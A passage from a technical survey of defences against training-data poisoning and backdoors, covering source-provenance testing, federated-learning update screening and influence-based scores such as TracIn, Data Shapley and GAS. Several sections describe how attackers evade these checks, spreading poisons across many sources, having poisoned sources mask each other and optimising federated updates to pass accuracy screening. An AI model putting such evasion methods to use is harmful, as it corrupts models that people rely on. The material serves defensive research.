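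The method needs records that the attacker can't forge. For example, a fraudster can misreport a credit card transaction but can't change which account it belongs to. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* proposes using such records, secured cryptographically, to protect training data directly instead of trying to detect poisons by machine learning. But an authentic record can accompany misleading data. A factory manager could release a pollutant next to a regulator's sensor on a day when the city's air is clean. The sensor would correctly sign every reading, but a model trained on the readings might not learn to associate the pollutant with bad air.

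### Testing sources with trusted data

If the defender has some trusted data to use as a validation set, the test has five steps:

1. Group the untrusted training points by source.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted points and another on all of them except those from one source.
3. Measure the accuracy of both models on the trusted data.
4. If the model trained without the source is more accurate, discard all of that source's points.
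5. Test the next source in the same way, using the points that remain.

RONI adds a candidate to a small training set, while this test removes a group from the full one. The first version had no rejection threshold, so it rejected any source whose removal reduced validation errors by even one.

Baracaldo and colleagues compared the provenance method with the calibrated RONI of 2010. In the main test, ten honest devices and two compromised ones supplied data for a support vector machine with two input features. The attacker poisoned the data by changing the labels of honest points and shifting their features, which lowered the undefended model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The provenance method started to help once the defender had 120 trusted points. With 280, the model was almost as accurate as one trained without poison. RONI did poorly even with larger trusted sets.

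One test used handwritten digits, with 20 of the optimised poisons of Biggio and colleagues among 120 training points. RONI needed at least 120 trusted points to do better than no defence, while the provenance method already helped a great deal when it had 90.

The next table gives some results from another test with the first attack, in which the number of points per device varied. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

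| Points per device | Devices compromised | All poison removed | No defence | RONI | Provenance method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 87.3% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% |
| 10 | 30% | 88.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% |
| 50 | 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% |
| 50 | 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 70 | 10% | 92.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% |
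| 70 | 30% | 93.0% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 72.8% |

The provenance method did much better than RONI when 30% of the devices were compromised, but still left the model about 20 percentage points below the accuracy it could have reached. When only 10% were compromised and each device supplied 50 data points, it did worse than no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that false rejections do more harm as groups grow, because each one discards all of an honest device's data.

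*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, later added a threshold. The defender takes trusted points in batches the size of one source and measures how much removing each batch changes accuracy. The defender then rejects a source if removing it raises accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. With 100 points per device, this version still improved the model when 70% of the data was poison, whereas the first version had stopped helping at 50%. The threshold is strict, however, because about 16% of honest sources exceed it if the changes follow a normal distribution.

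### What grouping saves

Suppose 12 sources supply 100 points each. With the RONI settings that Baracaldo and colleagues used, the defender tests each of the 1,200 points in ten training sets of 20 points, which requires training 12,000 "after" models. The provenance method requires 12 models, each trained without one of the sources, plus one model trained on all of them. The defender retrains that last model only after discarding a source, so if two sources fail, the total is at most 15 models.

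The provenance method trains 800 times fewer models than RONI but processes only about 14 times less training data, so it saves less computation than the model counts suggest. RONI's models train on 21 points each, or 252,000 in total, while the 15 larger models train on at most 18,000 in total. The gap widens as each source sends more data, because RONI must train more models while the number of sources stays the same.

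A single source among thousands may have no visible effect on a model trained on all of them. For such cases, the follow-up paper proposes drawing 10 to 20 sources at random, training on them with and without the suspect source, and averaging the results over several draws. RONI also uses a small training set, but it tests single points instead of sources.

### Spreading poison over many sources

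Grouping makes harm easier to see because the harm from poisons adds up faster than random variation does. Suppose each poison causes 0.1 extra validation errors on average, and the effect of any point has a standard deviation of 0.5 errors. If the effects are independent and add up, the total effect of 100 points has a standard deviation of 5 errors, because the deviation grows with the square root of the number of points. The next table shows what the defender can see when an attacker has 100 poisons and every source supplies 100 points.

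| Where the attacker puts the poisons | Unit tested | Average extra errors | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | One point | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All in one source | One source | 10 | 2 |
| 10 in each of 10 sources | One source | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 in each of 100 sources | One source | 0.1 | 0.02 |

An attacker who spreads the poisons over ten sources cancels the whole benefit of grouping. If the attacker spreads them over 100 sources, testing whole sources works worse than testing single points, because the variation among the 99 honest points in each source hides the one poison. Even if such a source fails the test, removing it also discards 99 honest points.

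The published experiments don't measure this weakness, because each device in them sent either only poison or none. How much protection grouping gives in practice depends on how hard it is for an attacker to control many sources. Poisoning ten factory sensors requires reaching ten factories, but an attacker may be able to open ten accounts on a website in a few minutes. If the attacker's sources share a broader feature, such as location or firmware version, the defender can group by that feature instead.

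Sources can also hide each other when they send the same poison. Suppose a learner gives each kind of input whichever label is more common for it in the training data. For one kind of input, honest sources supply 50 correct labels in total, and two dishonest sources supply 100 wrong ones each. If the defender removes one dishonest source, the wrong labels still outnumber the correct ones 100 to 50, so the model doesn't improve and the source passes the test. The other dishonest source passes for the same reason.

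Adding each source to trusted data would expose both, because 100 wrong labels would outnumber the 50 correct ones each time. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest this kind of test for future work, since they expect it to do better when much of the untrusted data is poison.

### Testing sources without trusted data

A defender who has no trusted data can build a validation set from the untrusted data by randomly splitting each source's points between training and validation. To test a source, the defender removes its points from the validation set, trains models with and without its training points, and compares them on the remaining validation points. If the source fails, the defender removes its points from both sets.

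Baracaldo and colleagues use a small simulation to show why a source's own points must be excluded from the validation set used to test it. The true boundary was at 0 on a line, but one source's mislabelled points had pushed the learned boundary to 2.84. Training without that source moved the boundary to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the new model's predictions didn't match the wrong labels in the validation set. When the source's points were removed from the validation set as well, accuracy rose from 82% to 93% and the source failed the test.

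This precaution doesn't protect against two sources working together. In a second simulation, source A sent mislabelled points at 5 and source B sent mislabelled points at 2.5, which together moved the boundary to 4.54. When the defender tested A, B's points were still in the validation set. Removing A moved the boundary back towards 0, so B's points were now counted as wrong instead of correct. Accuracy fell from 89% to 78%, which made A look useful. B can use a similar trick to make an honest source look harmful.

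The test did catch B, so Baracaldo and colleagues propose retesting the other sources whenever one fails. In the worst case, the number of models then grows with the square of the number of sources, so 1,000 sources require about a million models instead of about 1,000. They suggest first testing the sources whose points lie close to the boundary, because a helper such as B has to put its points there.

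Without trusted data, the method tolerated much less poison. In the handwritten digit test, it improved the model when less than 25% of the data was poison. At 25% and above, it was no better than having no defence.

### Screening updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many clients train a shared model on their own data and send a server only their changes to the model, called updates. The server combines the updates and sends the new model back for another round. It can't test single training points because it never receives them, so the smallest unit it can reject is one client's update.

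An attacker who controls a client can poison its data, but altering its update directly is more powerful. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) gave one of ten clients 1,000 mislabelled copies of a target image. This did not change how the shared model classified the target, because the server averaged that client's update with nine others. The attacker can overcome the averaging by multiplying the update by ten before sending it.

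Some servers combine updates in ways that limit the influence of extreme ones. Krum uses only the client model that is closest to its neighbours. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, and the median takes the middle value. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, designed indiscriminate attacks on these rules. Their compromised clients push the shared model in the opposite direction from where it would otherwise go. Against the trimmed mean, they send a value at or above the highest honest one for any parameter that honest training would lower, as *FedGraM* (2025) explains.

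Fang and colleagues then adapted RONI as a defence. For each client, the server combines the updates with and without that client's and measures the error rate of both models on a validation set:

impact = error rate with the client − error rate without it

The server discards the c updates with the largest impact, where c is the assumed maximum number of compromised clients. Fang and colleagues call this error-rate-based rejection. A second version, loss-based rejection, uses the model's loss instead of its error rate, which also reflects how confident the model is in each answer. Both versions discard c updates in every round, even when nobody is attacking.

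They tested the defences on handwritten digits with 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, and 100 validation images. The table shows the final model's error rate.

| Combining rule | Attack designed for | No attack | Attack, no screening | Error-based | Loss-based | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
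| Trimmed mean | Krum | 12% | 15% | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |
| Median | Krum | 13% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Loss-based rejection completely undid the trimmed-mean attack. Error-based rejection hardly helped and sometimes did harm, which Fang and colleagues attribute to discarding honest updates. The small validation set probably contributed too. With only 100 images, leaving out one of 100 clients will often change none of the predicted labels, so many clients would tie at zero impact and the server would choose among them almost at random. Loss-based rejection is less prone to such ties because the loss can change even when every predicted label stays the same.

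Neither version worked well against the Krum attack, in which compromised clients send models that lie close together so that Krum will choose one of them. The reason may be that when the server leaves out the chosen model, Krum can pick a near copy, and the error rate hardly changes.

These attackers tried to defeat the combining rule and did not account for the validation test. Researchers still use the attack as a benchmark. *FedGraM* tested its defence against the trimmed-mean version, and *XFED* (2026) ran the attack alongside newer ones against several robust combining rules.

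### Scoring each update separately

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, avoided the problem of near copies by applying each update to the current model by itself. If x stands for the current parameters, u for the update, γ for the learning rate (the size of the training step) and f(x) for the average loss on a few validation examples, the score is

score(u) = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

The first two terms give the fall in loss that the update would cause. The last term penalizes large updates, and ρ sets the weight of that penalty. The server ignores the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest, where b must be at least the number of faulty clients.

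Suppose the current loss is 0.900, and an honest update with a squared length of 20 would lower it to 0.860. If ρ is 0.0005, its Zeno score is 0.040 − 0.010 = 0.030. A faulty client that sends the same update with its sign reversed might raise the loss to 0.945, for a score of −0.045 − 0.010 = −0.055. If 12 faulty clients send this reversed update, all 12 get the same low score. Zeno therefore works even when most clients are faulty, while methods such as Krum and the median need an honest majority.

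Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier with 20 clients, of which 8 or 12 were faulty. Some faulty clients trained on wrong labels, and others reversed the sign of their updates. With 12 clients sending reversed updates, Zeno was the only method tested that kept training from failing completely.

It used only four validation images per round. So few images give a poor estimate of any one update's effect, but the server draws new ones every round, so the errors tend to average out. The server also draws them after the updates arrive, so an attacker can't tailor an update to them. Xie and colleagues estimate that scoring 20 clients this way takes less than half as much computation as Krum.

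But Zeno assumes that the server can draw examples like those the clients train on. Even in the experiments that gave each client different data, the server had access to all of it. This assumption is realistic if a company is distributing its own data among volunteers' computers, but less so if the data are private messages on people's phones. The faulty clients in these tests also didn't try to get a good score.

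### An attack that optimises for the accuracy check

Bhagoji and colleagues designed an attack to evade this kind of screening. The attacker controls one client and aims to make the shared model misclassify one chosen image. The server applies each client's update to the current model and measures validation accuracy. It rejects the update if the result is much less accurate than a model built from all the other updates.

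The attacker looks for the update u that minimises

λ L(target) + L(data) + ρ‖u − ū‖

L(target) is the loss on the chosen image when the attacker's wrong label counts as correct, so lowering it trains the model to make the mistake. L(data) is the ordinary loss on the attacker's honest training data. ū is the average of the other clients' updates in the previous round, so the last term keeps the attacker's update close to what honest clients send. λ and ρ weight the terms.

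The second term defeats the accuracy check because the attacker's honest data came from the same distribution as the validation set, so an update that does well on one will usually do well on the other. Unlike StingRay's attacker, who filtered poisons after making them, this one reduces the visible damage and pursues the target in the same calculation.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested the attack with ten clients on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes and shoes. The attacker wanted the model to classify one sandal as a sneaker. The server's check allowed validation accuracy to be up to ten percentage points lower. With only the first term, the attacker got the sandal misclassified but never passed the check. With all three terms, the update passed in 10 of 15 rounds, and the shared model still misclassified the sandal.

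Ten points is a generous limit, since it allows 1,000 extra errors on the 10,000 validation images. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried an attack that might pass a stricter limit. In each pass through the data, the attacker first optimises for the sandal, then takes more steps to restore ordinary accuracy and stay close to the honest updates. The resulting model's validation accuracy was close to the shared model's, and the attacker's update was about as far from the honest updates as they were from each other. When the server used Krum instead of averaging, it chose this attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds.

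### Asking clients to validate the model

The attack depends on the attacker having data that resemble the server's validation set. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, tried to take this advantage away by using other clients' private data for validation. Each round then has four steps:

1. The server combines the updates into a new model.
2. It sends the model to a random group of validating clients.
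3. Each of them compares the new model's errors in every class with the previous model's, using its own data. It votes against the new model if the errors have changed more than they normally do between rounds.
4. If enough clients vote against the new model, the server discards it and keeps the previous one.

The per-class comparison looks for side effects like those of the traffic-sign backdoors. An attacker can train the model not to show these side effects on familiar data, but this is harder for data from clients that collect different kinds.

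Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on small photographs and handwritten characters. The attacker tried to insert a backdoor triggered by a chosen image feature. None of the validating clients had images with that feature, so they could detect the backdoor only by its side effects. In the best configurations, BaFFLe detected every attack and wrongly rejected fewer than 5% of honest rounds. It also detected most attacks when the attacker knew about the defence and had made sure the poisoned update passed the check on the attacker's own data.

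This result is compatible with that of Bhagoji and colleagues. In their experiment, all clients had similar data, which makes it easy for an attacker to predict the outcome of the check. BaFFLe relies on clients having different data, and would presumably lose much of its advantage if their data were similar.

Compromised clients can also vote for a poisoned model or against a clean one, so Andreina and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients in any round are malicious. Because the vote is on the combined model, the server doesn't need to inspect any single client's update, which protects privacy. But the server also can't identify who sent the poison, so it has to discard every client's work from that round. If 10 of 100 clients were malicious and the server picked 10 at random to train in each round, only a third of rounds would be free of malicious clients. If BaFFLe caught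 every attack, the other two thirds would be wasted, which may be enough for an attacker who only wants to slow training.

### Where trusted data come from

Almost all of these methods need some examples the defender has good reason to trust. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest checking part of the data by hand or using sources in controlled places, such as sensors that a regulator watches in person. Fang and colleagues took 100 images from the test set. This is easy in an experiment, but it leaves open who would supply trusted images in practice.

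Koh and colleagues point out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could train on it alone and ignore everything else. The results of Baracaldo and colleagues illustrate this problem. In the table above, a model trained on all the honest data reached 91.4% when 70% of the devices were compromised and each device supplied 50 points. If there were ten devices, as in the follow-up, only 150 of the points were honest. Yet this model did better than any model in the table trained on data that the provenance method had screened. A defender with the 280 trusted points that the method needed in the main test could probably have trained on those alone and ignored the devices' data.

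That task had only two input features, so a few hundred examples were enough to learn it. On harder tasks, a validation set can be large enough for screening but too small to train a good model. A defender can measure an image classifier's accuracy to within about two percentage points with 1,000 labelled photographs, but a classifier trained on only 1,000 photographs would usually be poor. Narrow attacks take more trusted data to detect. Detecting the subgroup attack in the previous section took about 7,200 trusted items, and the smaller the subgroup, the closer the validation set has to come to the size of a training set.

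### When the reference data are poisoned

Defenders who lack the resources to check a validation set may draw it from the untrusted data. Suppose it has 1,000 items, of which 50 are poisons with wrong labels. A batch of similar poisons in the training data causes errors on 38 of the 950 clean items but makes the model agree with 45 of the 50 wrong labels. Measured accuracy rises by 0.7 percentage points, a net gain of 7 items, so the defender accepts the batch.

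A backdoor attack needs even less contamination of the validation set. A backdoor barely affects accuracy on clean items, so a few validation items with the trigger and the attacker's label can make the poisons look useful. The test may then also reject honest data that would have weakened the backdoor.

*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that many popular defences are sensitive to poisons in the data they assume is clean. It offers Meta-Sift, a method for finding a clean subset of a poisoned dataset. The method assumes that a model trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisons, however the attacker made them. It therefore looks for a subset that, when used for training, leaves the model with a high loss on the remaining poisons. The search takes two passes through the data and a few minutes.

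Meta-Sift selects only a small part of the clean data, because the risk of including a poisoned example grows with the number selected. It can reliably pick out about 5% of a dataset, for example 2,500 images out of 50,000. That is too few to replace the training set but enough for most defences that need a clean sample. Existing defences worked as well or better with these examples than with randomly chosen clean ones.

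The assumption may not hold for every attack. StingRay's altered apps are labeled harmless, and a model trained on clean data might well classify them as harmless with high confidence, so their loss would be low. A subset chosen for being easy to fit may also contain few unusual examples, and a validation set without them would miss attacks on unusual inputs.

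## From 2017: Cheaper estimates of a point's effect and how they are manipulated

Testing whole sources requires fewer models, but it doesn't identify which individual images or documents are poisons. Testing each point with RONI would have required training more than 50,000 networks per round for the image classifier that Suciu and colleagues attacked. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, a small network took 108.5 seconds to train on the same collection of photographs. At that speed, training 50,000 networks would take about nine weeks on one machine, although RONI's smaller training sets would shorten this.

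Starting in 2017, researchers proposed several ways to estimate a point's effect without training a separate model for each point. Two use gradients from a single training run, and two others train many models but use each model to help estimate every point's effect.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang introduced influence functions to deep learning in 2017. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, describe the method as an estimate of the leave-one-out effect. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on a training point z, which shows how that loss would change if each of the model's parameters rose slightly. Let g(v) be the same for an example v whose prediction interests the defender. The influence of z on v is

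I(z, v) ≈ (1/n) g(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here n is the number of training points, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the model's parameters. The result estimates how much the loss on v would rise if the defender removed z and retrained. A negative result means the model would do better on v without z. To screen with a validation set V, the defender can average the result over V and reject points whose average is strongly negative.

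The formula is very accurate for the simple learner from the StingRay discussion, which flags any item above the mean of its training data. With 1,000 clean points averaging 0 and 100 poisons at 2, the mean is 0.1818, and removing one poison lowers it to 0.1802. The exact fall is 0.001654, and the formula gives 0.001653.

The estimate is less reliable for neural networks. Its derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. H also has a row and a column for every parameter, so it would have about 16 quadrillion entries for one of the language models that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested, which has 125 million parameters. In practice, the software never writes out H and only approximates its effect on a gradient.

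### Tracing gradients during training

Pruthi and colleagues proposed a simpler estimate, TracIn, in 2020. It follows the loss on v through training and credits each fall or rise to the training points that the model was using at that moment. If z and v have similar gradients, a training step that lowers the loss on z also lowers the loss on v. The version that considers every training point at each saved copy of the model is

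TracIn(z, v) = Σ_t (η_t / b) g_t(z) · g_t(v)

The sum runs over the saved copies, η_t is the learning rate at that stage, and b is the number of training points in each step. The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. A positive score means training on z lowered the loss on v.

TracIn doesn't need H or the assumption of a single lowest point. The defender trains one model, saves copies at intervals, and computes the gradient of every training point at every copy. With 50,000 training points and ten copies, the defender computes 500,000 gradients. This takes far less computation than training 50,000 networks, and the defender can reuse the gradients for many examples v. But the defender must save the copies during training, so someone who receives only a finished model can't use the method.

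### Poisons that cover for one another

A more accurate estimate of the leave-one-out effect doesn't help if that effect is itself misleading. In the mean example, the attack succeeds because the mean is above the target of 0.15. Removing any one poison leaves the mean at 0.1802, so the attack still succeeds. The defender would have to remove 19 of the 100 poisons to stop it. Testing the poisons one at a time therefore shows, correctly, that removing any one of them doesn't change whether the attack succeeds. This is called masking, because the other poisons hide the effect of the one being tested.

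The size of the shift doesn't clearly identify the poisons either. Removing an honest point at 3 lowers the mean by more than removing a poison at 2. If the honest points follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 23 of the 1,000 lie above 2, and all of them appear more responsible for the error than any poison.

Adding up the poisons' individual effects also underestimates the damage. The falls in the mean from removing each of the 100 poisons separately total 0.165, but removing them all together lowers it by 0.182. The difference is small here because each poison shifts the mean by nearly the same amount regardless of the others. It can be much larger for a neural network, which may learn a backdoor completely from a fraction of the poisons and learn nothing more from the rest.

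*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* found this kind of masking in a network trained on 50,000 small photographs, 50 of which carried a trigger. The researchers removed random parts of the training data and retrained the network. Even with half of the data gone, including about half of the poisoned photographs, the network gave the attacker's label to a test image with the trigger as confidently as before.

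In a similar test with 20 poisons, they ranked all the training images by influence function, and only 2 poisons were among the top 190. To check whether poor estimates were to blame, they retrained the network 39 times, leaving out a different image each time. The omitted images included all 20 poisons and the images with the highest and lowest influence scores. For many of the poisons, the true leave-one-out effect was almost as small as for clean images, so a better estimate would still have missed them.

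### Averaging over training sets of different sizes

A poison that has no visible effect in the full training set may matter a great deal in a smaller one. Suppose an attacker adds 20 identical poisons, and the model learns the backdoor if at least five of them are in its training set. One poison then makes a difference only if exactly four of the other 19 are present. If the defender includes each training point in a subset with probability p, the chance of this is

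C(19, 4) p⁴ (1 − p)¹⁵

where C(19, 4) is 3,876, the number of ways to choose four poisons out of 19.

| Share of the training data in each subset (p) | Chance that adding one poison completes the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 40% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 0.7% |
| 100% (leave-one-out) | 0 |

The leave-one-out test fails in this example because too many other poisons remain in the training set. RONI with trusted data would also find nothing, because it adds one poison to a training set that contains no others, and one is not enough for the attack to work.

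Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, averages a point's effect over training sets of every size. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Let U(S) be the performance of a model trained on the subset S, measured on a validation set or on a single prediction. For a dataset of N points, the Shapley value of z is

φ(z) = (1/N) Σ_s (average of U(S + z) − U(S) over all subsets S of size s without z)

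where s runs from 0 to N − 1. The values of all the points add up to the difference in performance between a model trained on everything and one trained on nothing. In the example above, U rises from 0 to 1 when the backdoor is complete, and the 20 poisons are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/20.

An exact calculation needs a model for every possible subset of the N training points, or 2^N models. Sampling reduces the computation, but not enough for large networks. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* used 4.2 million evaluations of a very simple model to get a reference value for a dataset of only 1,000 handwritten digits.

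### The average marginal effect

The same paper proposes a cheaper average. The average marginal effect, or AME, is

AME(z) = E[U(S + z) − U(S)]

where E means the average over random subsets. The defender first draws p from a short list, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and then includes each point in S with probability p. If p can take any value between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, the AME equals the Shapley value.

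The researchers call RONI "sample-inefficient". When RONI trains a model to test one candidate, it learns about that candidate only. Their method estimates the effects of all the points from the same models:

1. Draw p, draw a subset and train a model on it.
2. Record how strongly the model predicts the wrong label for a known misclassified example.
3. Repeat this with many subsets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the recorded scores from which points each subset contained. The regression uses LASSO, which sets most of the coefficients to zero.
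5. Create a dummy partner for every point. It is randomly "included" in subsets in the same way, but no model ever trains on it. Select only points whose coefficients clearly exceed what the dummies achieve by chance.

If only k of the N points have an effect, the number of models needed is proportional to k log N, so it grows very slowly with the size of the dataset. The defender can also reuse the models to investigate another misclassified example, because the subsets don't depend on the example.

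The table gives results for several attacks. Precision is the share of selected points or sources that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned ones that the method selected. The model counts follow from the paper's settings. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers started each model from the full one and briefly retrained it on a subset.

| Attack | Poisoned | Models | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
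| Correctly labelled poisons, small photographs | 10 of 4,960 images | 980 | 96% | 100% |
| Trigger, small photographs | 50 of 50,000 images | 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 50 of 50,000 images | 18,700 | 98% | 87% |
| Trigger, small photographs | 20 of 49,970 images | 2,500 | 95% | 59% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 20 of 49,970 images | 15,000 | 99% | 65% |
| Wrong labels, handwritten characters | 10 of 3,578 writers | 1,900 | 100% | 79% |
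| Trigger, large photographs, fine-tuned | 5 of 5,025 web sources | 740 | 100% | 78% |
| Trigger, product reviews, fine-tuned | 11 of 1,000 sources | 2,600 | 99% | 97% |

The method rarely flags honest data, a clear advantage over RONI and tRONI. The result in the first row is also encouraging because those poisons come from the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, which hardly changes overall accuracy. But like tRONI, the method starts from a known misclassified example. The definition allows validation accuracy as the measure, but the experiments mostly measure effects on single predictions.

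At the lower recall figures, the attack may still work. If the defender removes 54% of 50 poisons, 23 remain, and the same kind of attack worked with 20 in the other test. The defender might then have to retrain, check the example again and repeat the search. The researchers also knew how many poisons there were, which helped them choose how many models to train. A real defender would have to guess the number of poisons.

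Varying the subset size was essential. On the handwritten characters, recall fell from 79% to 8% when every subset contained half of the data. The best size varied even between misclassified examples in the same experiment. For one example in the 20-poison test, subsets with 40% of the data revealed half of the poisons and subsets with 60% revealed none. For another, the larger subsets worked better. This supports the paper's criticism that RONI doesn't specify which subsets to draw.

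Fine-tuning reduced the time per model from 108.5 seconds to 7.9. The 12,500 models in the second row would take about 16 days to train one after another, and the 18,700 fine-tuned models would take less than two. Fine-tuning also makes the measurements noisier. In the 20-poison test, recall with 2,500 models was 59% when each was trained from scratch but only 0.8% with fine-tuning. Reaching 65% took 15,000 fine-tuned models.

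If the data have known sources, the defender can first search for suspicious groups of sources and then for individual sources within them. The researchers divided about 307,000 reviewers into 308 groups by the date of their first review, and poisoned the reviews of 15 people in two of the groups. With about 1,600 models, the two-stage search found 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false accusations, while searching directly for individuals with the same number of models found none. Concentrating the poison in two groups favoured the defender, since an attacker who opened accounts over a longer period would have spread it across more groups.

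### Mislabelled points are easier to find

Many poisoned points have wrong labels, and a defender can often find these without estimating their effect on anything else. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, use a version of the filter that discards points the model fits badly. They sort the training points by the probability the model gives each point's label, find where this probability rises most steeply, and discard every point below that rise. They then retrain the model and repeat the process, and two rounds were usually enough.

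They tested the filter on seven datasets in which 10% of the points were poisons designed to cause as many errors as possible. Every poison began as a clean point with its label changed. The attack lowered average accuracy from 96% to 89%, and the filter raised it to 94%. On unpoisoned data, the filter discarded about 2% of the points and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Müller and colleagues report false positive and false negative rates of about 0.02, but these appear to be shares of the whole dataset. They list a false negative rate of 0.09 for a random filter, although discarding 10% of the points at random would miss 90% of the poisons. Those missed poisons make up 9% of the dataset, which matches the reported rate. If the rates are shares of the whole dataset, the filter they tested missed about 22% of the poisons on average and 55% on the spam data.

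Gradient-based scores also tend to favour mislabelled points. The model fits a wrong label badly, so the loss and gradient are large, and a large gradient raises or lowers the score on many different examples. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* tests Representer Points, another quick score, which compares training points by the values in a network's last hidden layer. When ten writers had contributed 6,600 wrongly labelled characters, every writer it selected was one of the ten, whatever the value of its main setting. With 20 triggered photographs, its precision ranged from 0.6% to 69% depending on that setting, and finding the best value required knowing which photographs were poisoned. The number of poisons also differed greatly between the two tests, so the labels explain only part of the difference in results.

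A backdoor image also has a wrong label, but the network can learn the trigger so well that it soon gives that label a high probability. Checking the probability of each label would then miss the image, and may also miss correctly labelled poisons.

### Why successful poisons get low scores

Hammoudeh and Lowd showed that influence scores can do badly even on a very easy backdoor. They trained networks to distinguish photographs of frogs from photographs of airplanes, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane" to the 10,000 photographs. Networks trained without the zeros classified new handwritten zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always classified new ones as airplanes. The 150 zeros clearly caused this, so an influence score should have ranked them first.

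The four scores tested included influence functions and two versions of TracIn. None of them consistently put zeros among the five most influential points, and influence functions gave the highest scores to photographs of frogs.

Hammoudeh and Lowd trace the failure to the size of the gradients. In a two-class network with the usual loss, a training point's gradient is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability that the network assigns to the point's label. If q is 99.99% for a handwritten zero and 60% for a blurry photograph, this factor is 4,000 times as large for the photograph. Once the network has learned the zeros, their gradients are tiny, and so are their scores. TracIn does better than influence functions because it also includes gradients from early in training, before the network had learned the zeros.

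Their solution, renormalisation, divides each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters. Applied to TracIn, this gives a score they call GAS:

GAS(z, v) = Σ_t (η_t / b) cos(g_t(z), g_t(v))

The cosine is 1 if two gradients point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the gradient of v has length 1. A clean photograph with a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.2 contributes 1.0 to TracIn, while a poison with a gradient of length 0.01 and a cosine of 0.9 contributes only 0.009. With GAS, the contributions are 0.2 and 0.9, so the poison ranks first.

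A second version divides each layer's gradient by its own length. In one experiment, the first and last layers contained 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half the length of the target's gradient, so a match in the other layers could be missed without this step.

### Looking for the target

GAS and the AME can identify poisons once the defender has a misclassified example. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried to find that example automatically. They reasoned that a small number of poisons can change a prediction only if each of them affects it unusually strongly. Ordinary predictions usually depend on many weak influences. Their method, called FIT, searches a list of inputs for one with too many strong influences:

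1. Compute the GAS score of every training point for each input on the list.
2. For each input, subtract the median from the scores and divide by a measure of their spread that a few extreme values can't distort.
3. Take the κ-th largest result, where κ is a number chosen in advance, and rank the inputs by it.
4. Take the highest-ranked input as the likely target. Remove the training points with the most extreme scores for it, retrain, and repeat until the model's prediction for that input changes.

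For example, let κ be 10. If an input's scores over 10,000 training points follow a normal distribution, the tenth-largest score is about 3. If 50 poisons each score at least 8, the tenth-largest score is at least 8, and the input stands out.

Step 4 stops when the prediction changes, so the defender doesn't have to decide in advance how much data to remove. FIT also needs no trusted validation set and looks for narrow damage directly.

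Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it on four published attacks. One added short bursts of noise to recordings of spoken digits, and another put triggers in 1.5% of a set of photographs. The other two targeted single inputs and used 50 poisons each. One mixed them into 67,349 film-review texts, and the other mixed correctly labeled poisons into about 25,000 photographs.

When the target was known, GAS and its layer-by-layer version ranked the speech and text poisons almost perfectly. They found most of the poisons in the two image attacks, and did much better than the original scores. A defence designed for the image attack with correctly labelled poisons could stop it, but removed up to 4.3% of the clean data on average. FIT was able to identify targets using the same influence scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that for attacks with many targets, such as backdoors, finding one target is enough to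 disable the attack on almost all the others.

These results hold only if the target is on the list of inputs that the defender checks. For a backdoor, the list must include an input with the trigger. The approach therefore suits a company that can review suspicious inputs after they arrive better than one that must approve a model before release. The defender also needs the training data and saved copies of the model.

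An attack with fewer than κ poisons barely affects the κ-th largest result, and Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that such attacks are much harder to detect. With κ at 10, the single poisoned dog picture of Shafahi and colleagues would probably escape detection. A smaller κ would catch more of these attacks but also raise more false alarms, because networks can learn rare but legitimate cases from one or two examples, and a prediction for a similar case may depend strongly on those examples.

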